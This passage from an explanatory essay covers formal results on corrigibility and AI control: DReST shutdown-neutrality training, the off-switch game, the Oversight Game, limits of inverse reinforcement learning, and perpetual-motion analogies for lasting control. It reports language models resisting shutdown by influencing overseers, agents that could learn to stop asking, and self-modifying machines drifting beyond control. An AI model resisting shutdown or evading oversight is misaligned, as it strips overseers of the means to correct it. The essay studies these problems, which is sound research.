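To train such agents, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function called DReST. Cullen and colleagues then tested it on larger systems. In their grid games, an agent collects coins before a time limit and can press a button that delays its shutdown. It plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, its reward for a coin, measured as a share of the best total for the length it chose, is multiplied by

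$$\lambda^{\,a-(i-1)/k}$$

where k is the number of available lengths, a is how often it chose the same length in earlier rounds, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds. In the third round, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. Variety pays, but an agent without a memory can vary its choices only by making them at random.

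Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality on a scale where 0 means the agent always picks the same length and 1 means it picks two lengths equally often. On 200 grids not used in training, agents trained with DReST by two different algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77, while agents trained with ordinary rewards scored 0. The DReST agents also scored higher on the researchers' measure of usefulness, with 0.74 against 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents, perhaps because random choices made them less likely to overfit. After training, a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, picked the best long option in 436 of 1,000 test prompts and the best short option in the other 564.

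They also gave language models 100 prompts in which they could resist shutdown by influencing a human overseer. The ordinary model did so 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent, which is close to chance. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports tests in which a model had to give something up to influence shutdown. DReST training reduced the average probability of doing so from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The share of prompts on which interference was the most likely choice fell from 59 to 1 per cent for Qwen and from 53 per cent to zero for Llama. This is a large improvement, but an agent that satisfied Neutrality+ would never give anything up to influence shutdown.

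### Uncertainty about the goal

The robot in Soares and colleagues' problem knows its utility function. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relaxed that assumption in 2017 in the off-switch game. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) summarises the off-switch game as showing that an agent will permit intervention only if it is uncertain about its own utility function and treats the human's decision as evidence about that function.

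Suppose a robot believes that an action is worth +1 to Ann with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and Ann always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

$$0.6(1-e)-0.4e=0.6-e$$

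This beats acting as long as e is below 0.4. The robot defers even though it shares Ann's goal and expects the action to be good, because her decision contains information it lacks.

The same calculation shows that waiting beats acting only when e is below 1 − p, where p is the robot's probability that the action is good. A robot that is 99 per cent sure defers only to somebody who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. This policy is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified, but a robot that is confidently wrong will ignore Ann in the cases where she most needs the switch.

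Overman and Bayati cite a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues that private information can also lead an agent to resist shutdown, even if it has the right goals. Suppose a boiler makes an alarming noise that the robot knows is harmless but Ann does not. Ann would switch everything off, so a robot that shares her goals may serve them better by not consulting her.

Uncertainty and incomplete preferences are compatible, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for using both. It treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person. The "non-Archimedean" utilities in its title are strictly ranked values, like the higher and lower goods in Lexical Totalism.

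### Agreeing on many values or a few

Nayebi also uses strictly ranked values, as a way around his own impossibility results. Nayebi (2025), in *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, considers N agents, who may be people or AI systems, and M objectives, such as honesty and harmlessness. The agents exchange messages until they very probably have nearly the same expectations about every objective. Even if they are all rational and cooperative and have unlimited computing power, the communication they need in the worst case grows at least in proportion to

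$$M N^2$$

Doubling the number of objectives at least doubles the communication required, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. If the AI systems have to agree only with people and not with each other, the communication required grows linearly with the number of agents.

A second set of bounds involves D, the number of distinguishable situations the objectives may depend on. D can be very large, since thirty yes-or-no facts are enough to distinguish more than a billion situations. Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the resources required also grow in proportion to D. For agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling, the resources required can grow exponentially in D when rare events matter.

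Nayebi concludes that aligning AI with all human values is intractable. The bound on the number of objectives, M, doesn't show this by itself, because a requirement that grows in proportion to M is often manageable. It becomes unmanageable when M is enormous, as in his extreme case of a separate objective for every situation. Real values are probably less independent than that, since anyone who knows that Ann objects to burns can guess that she objects to scalds. Nayebi argues that problems that are hard in his idealised model will be at least as hard in the real world, but a worst-case bound doesn't show that typical values are hard to communicate.

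He proposes to avoid the cost by asking for agreement on only five objectives, in strict order of priority:

1. Defer to people by waiting for approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Keep the impact of each action low.
5. Do the task well.

Nayebi proves that no single unrestricted reward can guarantee corrigibility in general, because an agent could trade safety for performance. He prevents such trades by ranking the objectives, limiting the size of each, and leaving large enough gaps between their weights. For example, if the task can earn at most 100 points and disabling the off switch loses 1,000, no success at the task makes up for disabling it. He proves that the best policy under his conditions is corrigible over many steps, and that the probability of failure grows only linearly with errors in learning and planning.

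A commenter on Nayebi's post objected that an agent with strictly ranked goals might never act on any goal but the first, because even a slight change in the probability of satisfying that goal would outweigh everything ranked below it. Nayebi replied that his four safety objectives are tests of the next step rather than long-range forecasts. He said that waiting for approval fully satisfies the first objective, and that the impact test depends only on whether the step is reversible compared with doing nothing. The commenter accepted this but thought it would be hard in practice to build an AI that is short-sighted in the right way. Nayebi leaves open how well the scheme would work with current language models.

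He also proves, by a reduction to the halting problem, that nobody can verify the corrigibility of every agent that an attacker might have modified. However, a randomised procedure can verify in polynomial time that an agent is safe over a fixed number of steps, so he recommends repeated short-term checks.

### The conditions of a possibility theorem

Theorems that guarantee safety can also depend on demanding conditions. In Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game, an AI chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The human can correct or stop the AI only if it asks and she has chosen to oversee. The main theorem is that if the AI gains by acting alone instead of asking, doing so cannot make the human worse off.

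The theorem has two conditions. The game must be a Markov potential game, which means that each player's value consists of a shared part, Φ, and a part that the player's own policy cannot affect:

$$V_{AI}=\Phi+U_{AI}(\pi_H),\qquad V_H=\Phi+U_H(\pi_{AI})$$

Here π_H is the human's policy and π_AI is the AI's. The other condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that U_H doesn't fall when the AI acts alone instead of asking.

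In the proof, the human's policy stays the same when the AI stops asking, so U_AI also stays the same. Any gain for the AI must therefore come from a rise in Φ. The human gets the same rise, and U_H doesn't fall, so she cannot be worse off.

The safety result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that the players share Φ. The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the human and the AI identical rewards, so whatever benefits the AI benefits the human by definition. But a developer who could reliably give an AI the human's reward would already have solved much of the problem.

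Overman and Bayati also relax their conditions and calculate how much of the guarantee remains. If the two players' values never differ by more than δ, the human is certain to gain only when the AI gains more than 2δ. If their rewards differ from a common reward by at most κ at each step, the human's loss is at most

$$\frac{4\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount factor, which determines how much future rewards count. In one of their experiments, an agent crosses a grid that contains lava, with γ = 0.99. If κ were 0.1, the amount they charge for asking a single question, the human could lose up to 40. The penalty for entering the lava is 50, so even a small private interest leaves room for a loss nearly as bad as the accident that oversight is meant to prevent.

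They also trained two language models, one playing the AI and one playing the human, on scenarios with risky tools such as smart locks and trading accounts. The AI player learned to ask at 99.4 per cent of the risky points and only 3.9 per cent of the safe ones. However, both players trained on the same reward, and no people took part. An AI with a different reward might learn not to ask, and the human would then be unable to intervene under the rules of the game.

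## No-free-lunch theorems and learning values from behaviour

In the off-switch game, the robot waits because Ann's decision is evidence about what she wants. A developer might extend this idea and have a system infer a person's goals from everything she does. This technique, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. One theorem implies that behaviour alone can never reveal the goals. It resembles the no-free-lunch theorems, an older group of results about learning from examples.

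### Schaffer's conservation law

A learner sees some cases with the right answers and has to predict the answers for cases it hasn't seen. In *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, Schaffer (1994) proved that a learner that beats guessing in some situations must do worse than guessing, to an equal degree, in others.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. The learner has tasted six kinds and has to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. The table gives the share of correct predictions for each possible truth about those two kinds.

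| Prediction | Both tasty | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasty | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Only the first | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Only the second | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Any prediction the learner makes about an unseen bowl is correct in half of the possible cases, so its average accuracy is 50 per cent however many unseen bowls there are. The six bowls it has already tasted don't change this. Even if all six were disgusting, predicting that neither unseen bowl is tasty would do no better on average than predicting that both are.

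Scientists often choose between prediction methods by testing each on data they have held back and keeping the most accurate. Keeping the least accurate method would work just as well, averaged over all possible problems (Wolpert, 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*).

### Why learning works anyway

These averages give every possible problem the same weight, which amounts to assuming that a separate coin toss settles each answer. Past answers then carry no information about future ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that, on this assumption, a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that the assumption is equivalent to saying that learning is impossible. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal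 and Opposite Reaction?*, accept Schaffer's law but think it relevant only in "a uniformly random universe".

Our universe has regularities, and we can measure them by how far data can be compressed. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If all strings of n bits are equally likely, the chance that a program at least k bits shorter than the string can print it is at most

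$$2^{1-k}$$

For k = 10, that is 1 in 512. Almost all random data is therefore incompressible. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) shows that real datasets, by contrast, compress well. It also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. Networks designed for images could compress data on airline delays and advertising clicks. GPT-3 assigned higher probability to simpler number sequences, and so did language models with random, untrained parameters. Goldblum and colleagues argue that this match between networks and the world explains why one kind of model can learn so many different tasks.

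Wolpert replies that he never claimed all problems are equally likely, and that regularities alone don't justify any particular method. In the oatmeal example, suppose the two unseen bowls are always alike, and are equally likely to be tasty or not. Despite this regularity, all four predictions still average 50 per cent, as the "both tasty" and "neither" columns show. For the related problem of searching for the best option, Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact conditions under which all methods do equally well. Some unequal weightings meet these conditions, but Igel and Toussaint report that the classes of problems people face in practice are unlikely to have the necessary symmetry.

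A learner therefore needs a world whose regularities match its preferences among hypotheses. This relaxation narrows the range of problems, and every learner that works in practice is evidence that the narrowing is justified.

### Three explanations of the same choices

Suppose Ann buys a packet of cigarettes every Monday and throws it away every Tuesday. Most people would guess that she is trying to quit and keeps giving in. That guess has two parts, what she wants and how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent the first part by a reward function R and the second by a "planner" p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. An explanation fits her behaviour π if

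$$p(R)=\pi$$

They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the equation true. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. Any goal at all is therefore compatible with what Ann does. Three explanations fit every action she takes:

- She is perfectly rational. She wants to buy cigarettes on Mondays and throw them away on Tuesdays.
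- She is perfectly anti-rational. She wants the reverse, and always picks the option that is worst for her.
- She has no goals. Every outcome is equally good to her, and she follows a fixed routine.

The choice between explanations matters to anyone who wants to help her, and an assistant that accepted any of these three would not help her quit. It would buy the cigarettes for her if it accepted the first, try to stop her throwing them away if it accepted the second, and have no reason to do anything if it accepted the third.

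The assistant also can't find a plan that is reasonably good whatever Ann wants. Suppose that, for some goal, the best plan is worth 10 and the worst is worth 0. A plan worth 7 falls 3 short of the best if Ann has that goal, and 7 short if she has the opposite one. For any plan, these two losses add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. In the general version, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt and colleagues, whatever the system does, there is some goal for which its loss is at least half of the worst possible.

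### Why simplicity doesn't help

A preference for simple explanations, often called Occam's razor, gets around the ordinary no-free-lunch theorems, since the hypothesis that the sky will stay blue is simpler than the hypothesis that it will turn green tomorrow. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't get around their no-free-lunch result.

They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces both its planner and its reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function yields Ann's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The three explanations above add only a few lines to that description, which makes them about as simple as an explanation can be.

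Even if we had found the true explanation, we could reverse her goals and make her planner pursue the opposite of whatever goal it receives. The new program would give the same behaviour and need only two extra minus signs, so we cannot use simplicity to tell what she wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is much more complex than the three simple ones, because it has to specify every human bias and its size. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about complexity is a conjecture, but the result about reversed goals doesn't depend on it. The results do depend on the programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the true explanation is a single character, but they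 would already have to know that explanation to design the language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

In the oatmeal case, rival hypotheses make different predictions about the unseen bowls, so tasting them can show whether the simple hypothesis was right. But the explanations of Ann's behaviour all predict the same actions for the rest of her life, so nothing she does can show which one is right. The theorem is therefore a case of what Brcic and Yampolskiy call indistinguishability.

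### Other settings and inner workings

If Ann were known to be perfectly rational, watching her in many different environments would reveal her goals, apart from harmless changes of scale. Watching her in more environments doesn't help when her rationality is unknown, because the proof already allows the observer to know what she would do in every situation, and each of the three explanations extends equally well to a new environment.

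Information about how a person reaches her decisions could help identify her goals. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confident manner, that he has a better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action through different calculations. An observer who could read her calculation and knew what each part of it stood for could tell which goal she had, but nobody can yet read a human brain that way.

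A developer can also settle for a system that imitates Ann. All three explanations are then good enough, because they all predict what she does, but the system will also keep buying cigarettes. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) takes a similar approach to games, and looks for a reward function that approximately preserves the players' behaviour rather than the true reward function.

### Assuming a model of human error

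Most methods assume that people are noisily rational, as the Bradley–Terry model does for labellers. They multiply every reward by a number β, where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Noisy rationality rules out the anti-rational explanation, because the better option is always more likely to be chosen.

Several reward functions still fit the behaviour, since we can often make an early reward larger and a later one smaller without changing any choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no amount of data removes this ambiguity, although further assumptions can. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that we can identify the reward function exactly if we know one way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation, such as doing nothing, if that is always worth zero. These results don't overturn Armstrong and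 Mindermann's theorem, because they assume how people turn goals into choices.

The assumption of noisy rationality is also false, because people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. If Ann gives in nearly every Monday, a method that assumes all mistakes are random will infer that she wants the cigarettes.

### How much a small error can matter

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how accurate the model of human behaviour has to be. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both functions give the same ranking of all possible ways of behaving, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

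A wrong value of β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred rewards, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But Skalse and Abate prove that if the model is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible.

To see how this happens, suppose Ann can do nothing, which is worth 0, or follow a plan that brings a reward of a today and b tomorrow. With β = 1, she chooses the plan about 73 per cent of the time, so it must be worth 1 to her. She values tomorrow's rewards at 90 per cent of today's, but the algorithm assumes 91 per cent. It therefore looks for rewards that satisfy

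$$a+0.91\,b=1$$

One solution is a = −909 and b = 1,000. With these rewards and Ann's true rate, the plan is worth −909 + 900 = −9, so a system that used both would avoid it, although she likes it.

Wrong beliefs about the results of actions have the same effect. Suppose Ann steps to the right on an icy floor and is equally likely to land directly to her right or on either neighbouring diagonal. A reward of 1 for all three landings averages 1. So does a reward of −1 for landing directly to her right and 2 for each diagonal. The two lead to the same behaviour on ice, but on a dry floor the first rewards stepping right and the second penalises it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of circumstances missing from the model. For instance, if a navigation system had no data about a road closure,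 it might infer that drivers prefer the detour.

Tiny errors in the record of a person's behaviour can also reverse the inferred goal. If Ann picks tea over coffee 50.1 per cent of the time, a slight miscount would make coffee look like her favourite. This counts as a complete reversal on Skalse and Abate's scale, which doesn't measure how strong a preference is. The mistake hardly matters if Ann is almost indifferent, but it matters if she has a strong preference and chooses carelessly. Her choices alone don't show which is true.

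These worst-case results don't show how large the error usually is. The discounting example needs two huge rewards that nearly cancel out. Skalse and Abate suggest that a developer might avoid such cases by considering only certain reward functions, such as simple ones, as long as the true one is among them. They also suggest asking whether the inferred reward is close to the true one with high probability instead of always.

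*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions two ways to make the model itself more accurate: adding known biases by hand and learning the biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to learning biases from behaviour alone, so this approach has to start from some assumption, for example that people are close to noisily rational.

### Asking people and learning from text

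We could ask Ann whether she wants to quit, but formally her answer is one more piece of behaviour. The anti-rational explanation still fits if she also says the opposite of what she wants. To rule it out, we have to assume that people usually mean what they say about their goals, which is a modest assumption and far easier to accept than noisy rationality.

But what people say about themselves is unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of survey questions changed how people described their own values. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. A system that relies on what people say therefore needs a way to select which of their answers to use.

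The same theorem applies when people judge each other, yet they often agree about what someone wants and what mistakes that person is making. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs, not derived from observation, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs "normative assumptions".

Books and conversations are full of judgments based on these assumptions, so a language model trained on text can learn that somebody who keeps throwing away her cigarettes probably wants to quit. This doesn't refute the theorem, because writing is also behaviour, and a model could predict what people write about Ann whether or not they are right about her. The developer adds the missing assumption by deciding to treat common human judgment as a good guide to what people want.

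That seems a minor drawback in everyday cases like Ann's, but it is more serious where judgments differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study that found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour. A model trained mostly on American text might therefore misread what an Indian user wants, even if it predicted her actions perfectly.

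## The comparison with perpetual motion and conservation laws

Each theorem so far covers only systems that fit its definitions. Some writers claim more broadly that lasting control of advanced AI is impossible in the way a perpetual motion machine is. If they are right, an overseer can reject any scheme for permanent safety without studying it, just as a physicist can reject a design for such a machine.

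### How a conservation law rejects a machine

Suppose an inventor shows Cara a wheel with hinged weights around its rim. The weights swing out on one side and fold in on the other, and he says that this imbalance will keep the wheel turning and grind corn forever. Cara can't see what is wrong with the hinges, but she can still do the accounts. Over any period,

$$E_{\text{out}}=E_{\text{in}}-\Delta E_{\text{stored}}$$

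After a full turn at a steady speed, every weight is back where it started, so the wheel's stored energy hasn't changed. Nobody has supplied any energy, so none is available to grind corn. Adding springs, magnets or a second wheel won't change this.

Cara can ignore the details because energy is a definite quantity that she can measure, and because the law covers every mechanism, including those nobody has invented yet. Physicists have also tested it for more than 150 years under very different conditions.

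Conservation of energy allows more kinds of lasting motion than people often assume. A frictionless wheel could turn forever if nothing took energy from it, and a clock can run for centuries if somebody keeps winding and repairing it.

### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), Yampolskiy compares controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine". The machine would have to be the most complex software ever written, work on the first try and stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, while modifying itself and dealing with hostile people. He says someone whose account is hacked can get a new password, but humanity would get no second chance. He repeated the comparison in September 2026 on another podcast, The Great Simplification, and said he was trying to publish more proofs.

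*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of disputes about AI risk, breaks his argument into premises. It lists the comparison with perpetual motion as a premise and classes it as a definition, so he doesn't derive it from anything else. The argument depends mainly on other premises, including that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely, and that a self-modifying system can store parts of its code outside itself, where a verifier won't find them. The first generalises from experience, and the second assumes that the system has access to external storage.

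Fridman objected that getting a model to do something unintended is very different from getting it to destroy civilisation. Yampolskiy answered that the possible damage grows with a system's capabilities. That is a good reason to worry more about flaws in powerful systems, but it doesn't mean that every flaw is catastrophic. An overseer needs a system with no fatal bugs, which is a weaker requirement than a system with no bugs at all.

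His written conclusion is also milder than the comparison suggests. *On Controllability of AI* accepts that people can achieve "safer AI", though not 100 per cent safe AI, and a summary by von Wendt and Ellen adds that the gain in safety is proportional to the effort people make. An electric motor might be a closer parallel, since no motor turns all its electricity into useful work but engineers have built motors that waste very little. Since Yampolskiy rejects partial safety where humanity's survival is at stake, the important question is how large the remaining risk would be.

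### Ellen's perpetual learning machine

Remmelt Ellen, who writes about the limits of AI control, compares a machine that keeps modifying itself in response to the world with a perpetual motion machine. He argues that if only a tiny fraction of the possible modifications are safe, the machine will eventually make an unsafe one. Unlike a supposed perpetual motion machine, which loses energy to its surroundings and stops, the learning machine would keep running but gradually stop working as its designers intended.

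The rarity of safe modifications doesn't establish this by itself, because a machine need not choose its modifications at random. Training can likewise find a correct function even though such functions are rare. Remmelt Ellen's *the convergent dynamic we missed* describes a mechanism that could push the modifications in a bad direction. Parts that happen to create the conditions for their own repair and replication will become more common. Chips and factories can tolerate, and sometimes need, temperatures and chemicals that would kill people, so the environment would drift away from what human bodies can survive. Ellen reports his mentor Forrest Landry's estimate that this would take less than 500 years. Ellen lists reasons it could be fast, such as the speed of hardware production, but gives no calculation.

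One critic replied that a superintelligent system could run many copies of itself, which would check each other's software and shut down any copy that had changed. Such checks can be very effective. If each copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong when the copies vote, and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and a majority of eleven about five times in 10¹⁶. In *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, a discussion of another of Ellen's posts, a critic claims that a well-designed successor could avoid corruption until the end of the universe.

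Ellen answers that methods for correcting flipped bits don't extend to faults such as computer viruses, a model's false statements or unexpected interactions between factories. He is right that comparing copies only preserves what is already there, including a bad goal, and a machine that learns has to change. But a designer can keep some parts fixed and let others learn, as in the heating controller, where a separate checker enforced a temperature cap. To prove his conclusion, Ellen would have to show that no such arrangement can control the outcomes that matter.

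He argues that no machine can track all the microscopic side effects of its own parts, because monitoring any piece of code takes more code than the piece contains. Remmelt (2025) adds in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* that evolution works through every physical interaction, whereas a control program works only through digital processing. But controlling an outcome doesn't always require tracking its causes. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without tracking air molecules, because any disturbance that matters shows up in the temperature. Harms that no instrument would show in time are harder to control.

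Ellen's point about selection is more troubling. A system that removes every harmful variant it detects leaves the undetectable ones to spread, just as a farmer who pulls up every weed she recognises leaves the weeds that look like her crop. This could defeat a safety check that worked well at first, but only if harmful variants keep arising and can copy themselves.

Another reader thought that Ellen had given reasons to call the problem unsolvable in practice, but no proof that it is unsolvable in principle. Ellen replied that being unsolvable in practice would be enough to justify restricting AI development. That may be true, but showing it would require evidence about how fast harmful variants spread and how well people can stop them, whereas a physicist can rule out the inventor's perpetual motion wheel without comparable evidence.

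### Yudkowsky's overcomplicated machine

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a plan for handing safety research over to AI systems. Yudkowsky asked in a comment how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could come to trust an AI's arguments. If the judges of an essay contest always reward reassuring essays, an AI trained on their verdicts will learn to reassure them. He suspected that a long plan that never clearly states its key idea was like a perpetual motion machine so complicated that its inventor can no longer follow how the conservation laws apply to it.

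Clymer responded with an example. Developers would build an AI that faithfully imitated a top researcher's work over three months, use it to build and check one that imitated six months of work, and continue until the systems could do decades of work. Each step would be small enough for the previous system to check. Another participant objected that many short jobs can't always replace one long one, because some calculations must happen in sequence. Clymer said he had meant the scheme only as an illustration, and agreed that it depends on the first systems not faking good behaviour, which he regarded as the main problem for people to solve.

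Yudkowsky asked where the trust comes from, much as Cara asks where the wheel gets its energy. The answer was the honesty of the first systems, which nobody has yet shown how to guarantee.

The commenter Noosphere89 objected that the evidence for thermodynamics exceeds the evidence against any alignment plan by "billions or trillions of bits". One bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a claim, so 30 bits turn even odds into about a billion to one. The figure can't be literal, because even a one-in-a-billion chance that physicists have all made the same mistake would limit the evidence to about 30 bits. The evidence for thermodynamics is still stronger, because many experiments could have exposed a failure of energy conservation, whereas nobody has stated a comparable law about AI precisely enough to test it.

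Yudkowsky answered that he was asking how people planned to get behaviour they don't know how to verify, not claiming that thermodynamics forbids it. His use of the comparison is therefore the easiest of the three to defend, since it criticises an explanation and doesn't claim that success is impossible. But a sound argument need not have a short key idea. For example, the proof about five-state Turing machines has millions of cases, but readers can trust it because a program checked it.

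### Looking for a conserved quantity

A proof based on the comparison would have to define the quantity that a safe AI system would need to create from nothing. Ellen writes of a machine's potential to run as intended, but gives no way to measure it before and after a change. Schaffer's conservation law defines its quantity, but holds only for an average over all possible problems.

Information is a better candidate. Let V stand for people's values, R for the ratings they give a model's answers, and M for the trained model. If the model learns about V only through R, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality states that

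$$I(V;M)\le I(V;R)$$

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. No training method, however clever, can get more information about people's values out of the ratings than the ratings contain. This has the generality of a conservation law, and it supports Yudkowsky's worry about the essay contest.

However, the inequality doesn't rule out safe AI. Models also learn from books and experiments, and the inequality limits the information a system gets but not what it can work out from that information. For example, the number 8,633 already determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so finding them takes computation but no new information.

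### Correction from outside

Under the second law of thermodynamics, entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, doesn't decrease in a closed system. A refrigerator isn't closed, so it can reduce the entropy of its contents by using electricity and releasing heat into the kitchen. An AI system isn't closed either, because people can retrain it, restore it from a backup or replace it, so its behavior doesn't depend only on its own tendency to drift.

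Such corrections do require some energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. At that minimum, erasing a trillion faulty bits would release three billionths of a joule. Real computers use far more energy than this, but they can keep making corrections for as long as they have power without violating the laws of thermodynamics.

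Yampolskiy thinks that people can keep up with AI systems for a while, but that the gap in intelligence will eventually become too large. This is the claim that a weaker supervisor can't check a stronger system, and thermodynamics doesn't add any support for it. Ellen is concerned with machinery that produces its own parts and no longer needs people. Such machinery might well receive no outside correction. But this assumes that people will build machinery that doesn't need them, and they could relax that assumption by always keeping the system dependent on them for parts or power.

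### How risk accumulates

Even if no law forbids lasting safety, a small yearly risk could still make disaster almost certain. If the chance of a catastrophe in year t is pₜ, given that none has happened before, the chance of surviving T years is

$$S_T=(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_T)$$

The long-run result depends on how quickly the yearly risk falls. The table adds a slower decline to the constant and halving risks from the discussion of failure rates:

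| Yearly risk | Survival after 100 years | Survival in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0% |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 95% | 0% |
| 1%, then halving every year | 98% | 98% |

If no single year makes catastrophe certain, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the yearly risks add up to a finite total, as they do in the last row. In the middle row, the yearly risks shrink but their total grows without limit, so a catastrophe is certain eventually. Even so, the chance of survival would take about 10³⁰ years to fall to one half, so a proof of eventual failure means little without an estimate of how soon the failure would happen.

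To establish the pattern in the first row, somebody would have to prove that no safety improvement can bring the yearly risk below some level above zero. Yampolskiy points out that a system might make a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ in total. If each decision carried an independent risk, that risk would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻²¹ to keep the total under 1 per cent. But the risks aren't independent when decisions share a safeguard such as a temperature cap, which stops every dangerous command if it works and may stop none if it is broken.

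A risk estimate can also reflect ignorance about which kind of system people have built. Suppose a system is equally likely to be permanently safe or to carry a 2 per cent risk every year. The risk in the first year is 1 per cent, as in the table, but the chance of surviving a century is 57 per cent, and the chance of surviving any longer period stays above 50 per cent.

The halving pattern is also hard to establish, because it requires showing that the yearly risk falls by a roughly constant factor even as systems become more capable. A clean record can't show this. By the rule for clean tests, n years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of about 3/n on a constant yearly risk, and these bounds, like the risks in the middle row, add up to an unlimited total. A convincing case would need a reason for the risk to fall. For random errors, the voting copies provide one, because adding two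 copies a year would cut the chance of a wrong bit more than a hundredfold each time. But if all the copies share a design flaw, the risk can't fall below the level set by that flaw, however many copies are added.

In 2006 Yudkowsky described what an impossibility proof would have to show. In one version, it would show that an AI cannot modify itself many times while people know that its total chance of failure stays low. Ellen distinguishes two such claims, a weaker one that nobody can establish an upper limit on the long-term risk of human extinction and a stronger one that the risk approaches certainty. The weaker claim doesn't imply the stronger one, because a system could follow the halving pattern without anyone being able to prove it.

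The same arithmetic applies to a world without advanced AI. In *designing for perpetual control*, a discussion of Ellen's argument, one reader points out that humanity also never stops learning and accumulates a risk of destroying itself. Yampolskiy agrees that nobody has ever created a safe human. He told The Great Simplification that people can still restrain one another because they have roughly equal power, but that this would no longer work against something vastly more intelligent. This difference in power is serious, but it would matter just as much over ten years as over eternity.

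### Von Neumann's theorem and Bell's

Comparing these theorems to the impossibility of perpetual motion makes them seem as authoritative as physics, but not all impossibility proofs in physics have held up. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of different measurement results. A hidden-variable theory adds further facts that determine each result in advance. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that no such theory could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics.

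His proof assumed that if one quantity is the sum of two others, their hidden values must add up in the same way. Measuring a particle's spin in either of two perpendicular directions gives +1 or −1, in suitable units. In quantum mechanics, the sum of these two quantities is also measurable, and the result is always +√2 or −√2. But two hidden values of +1 or −1 can add up only to −2, 0 or 2, so no hidden values satisfy the assumption.

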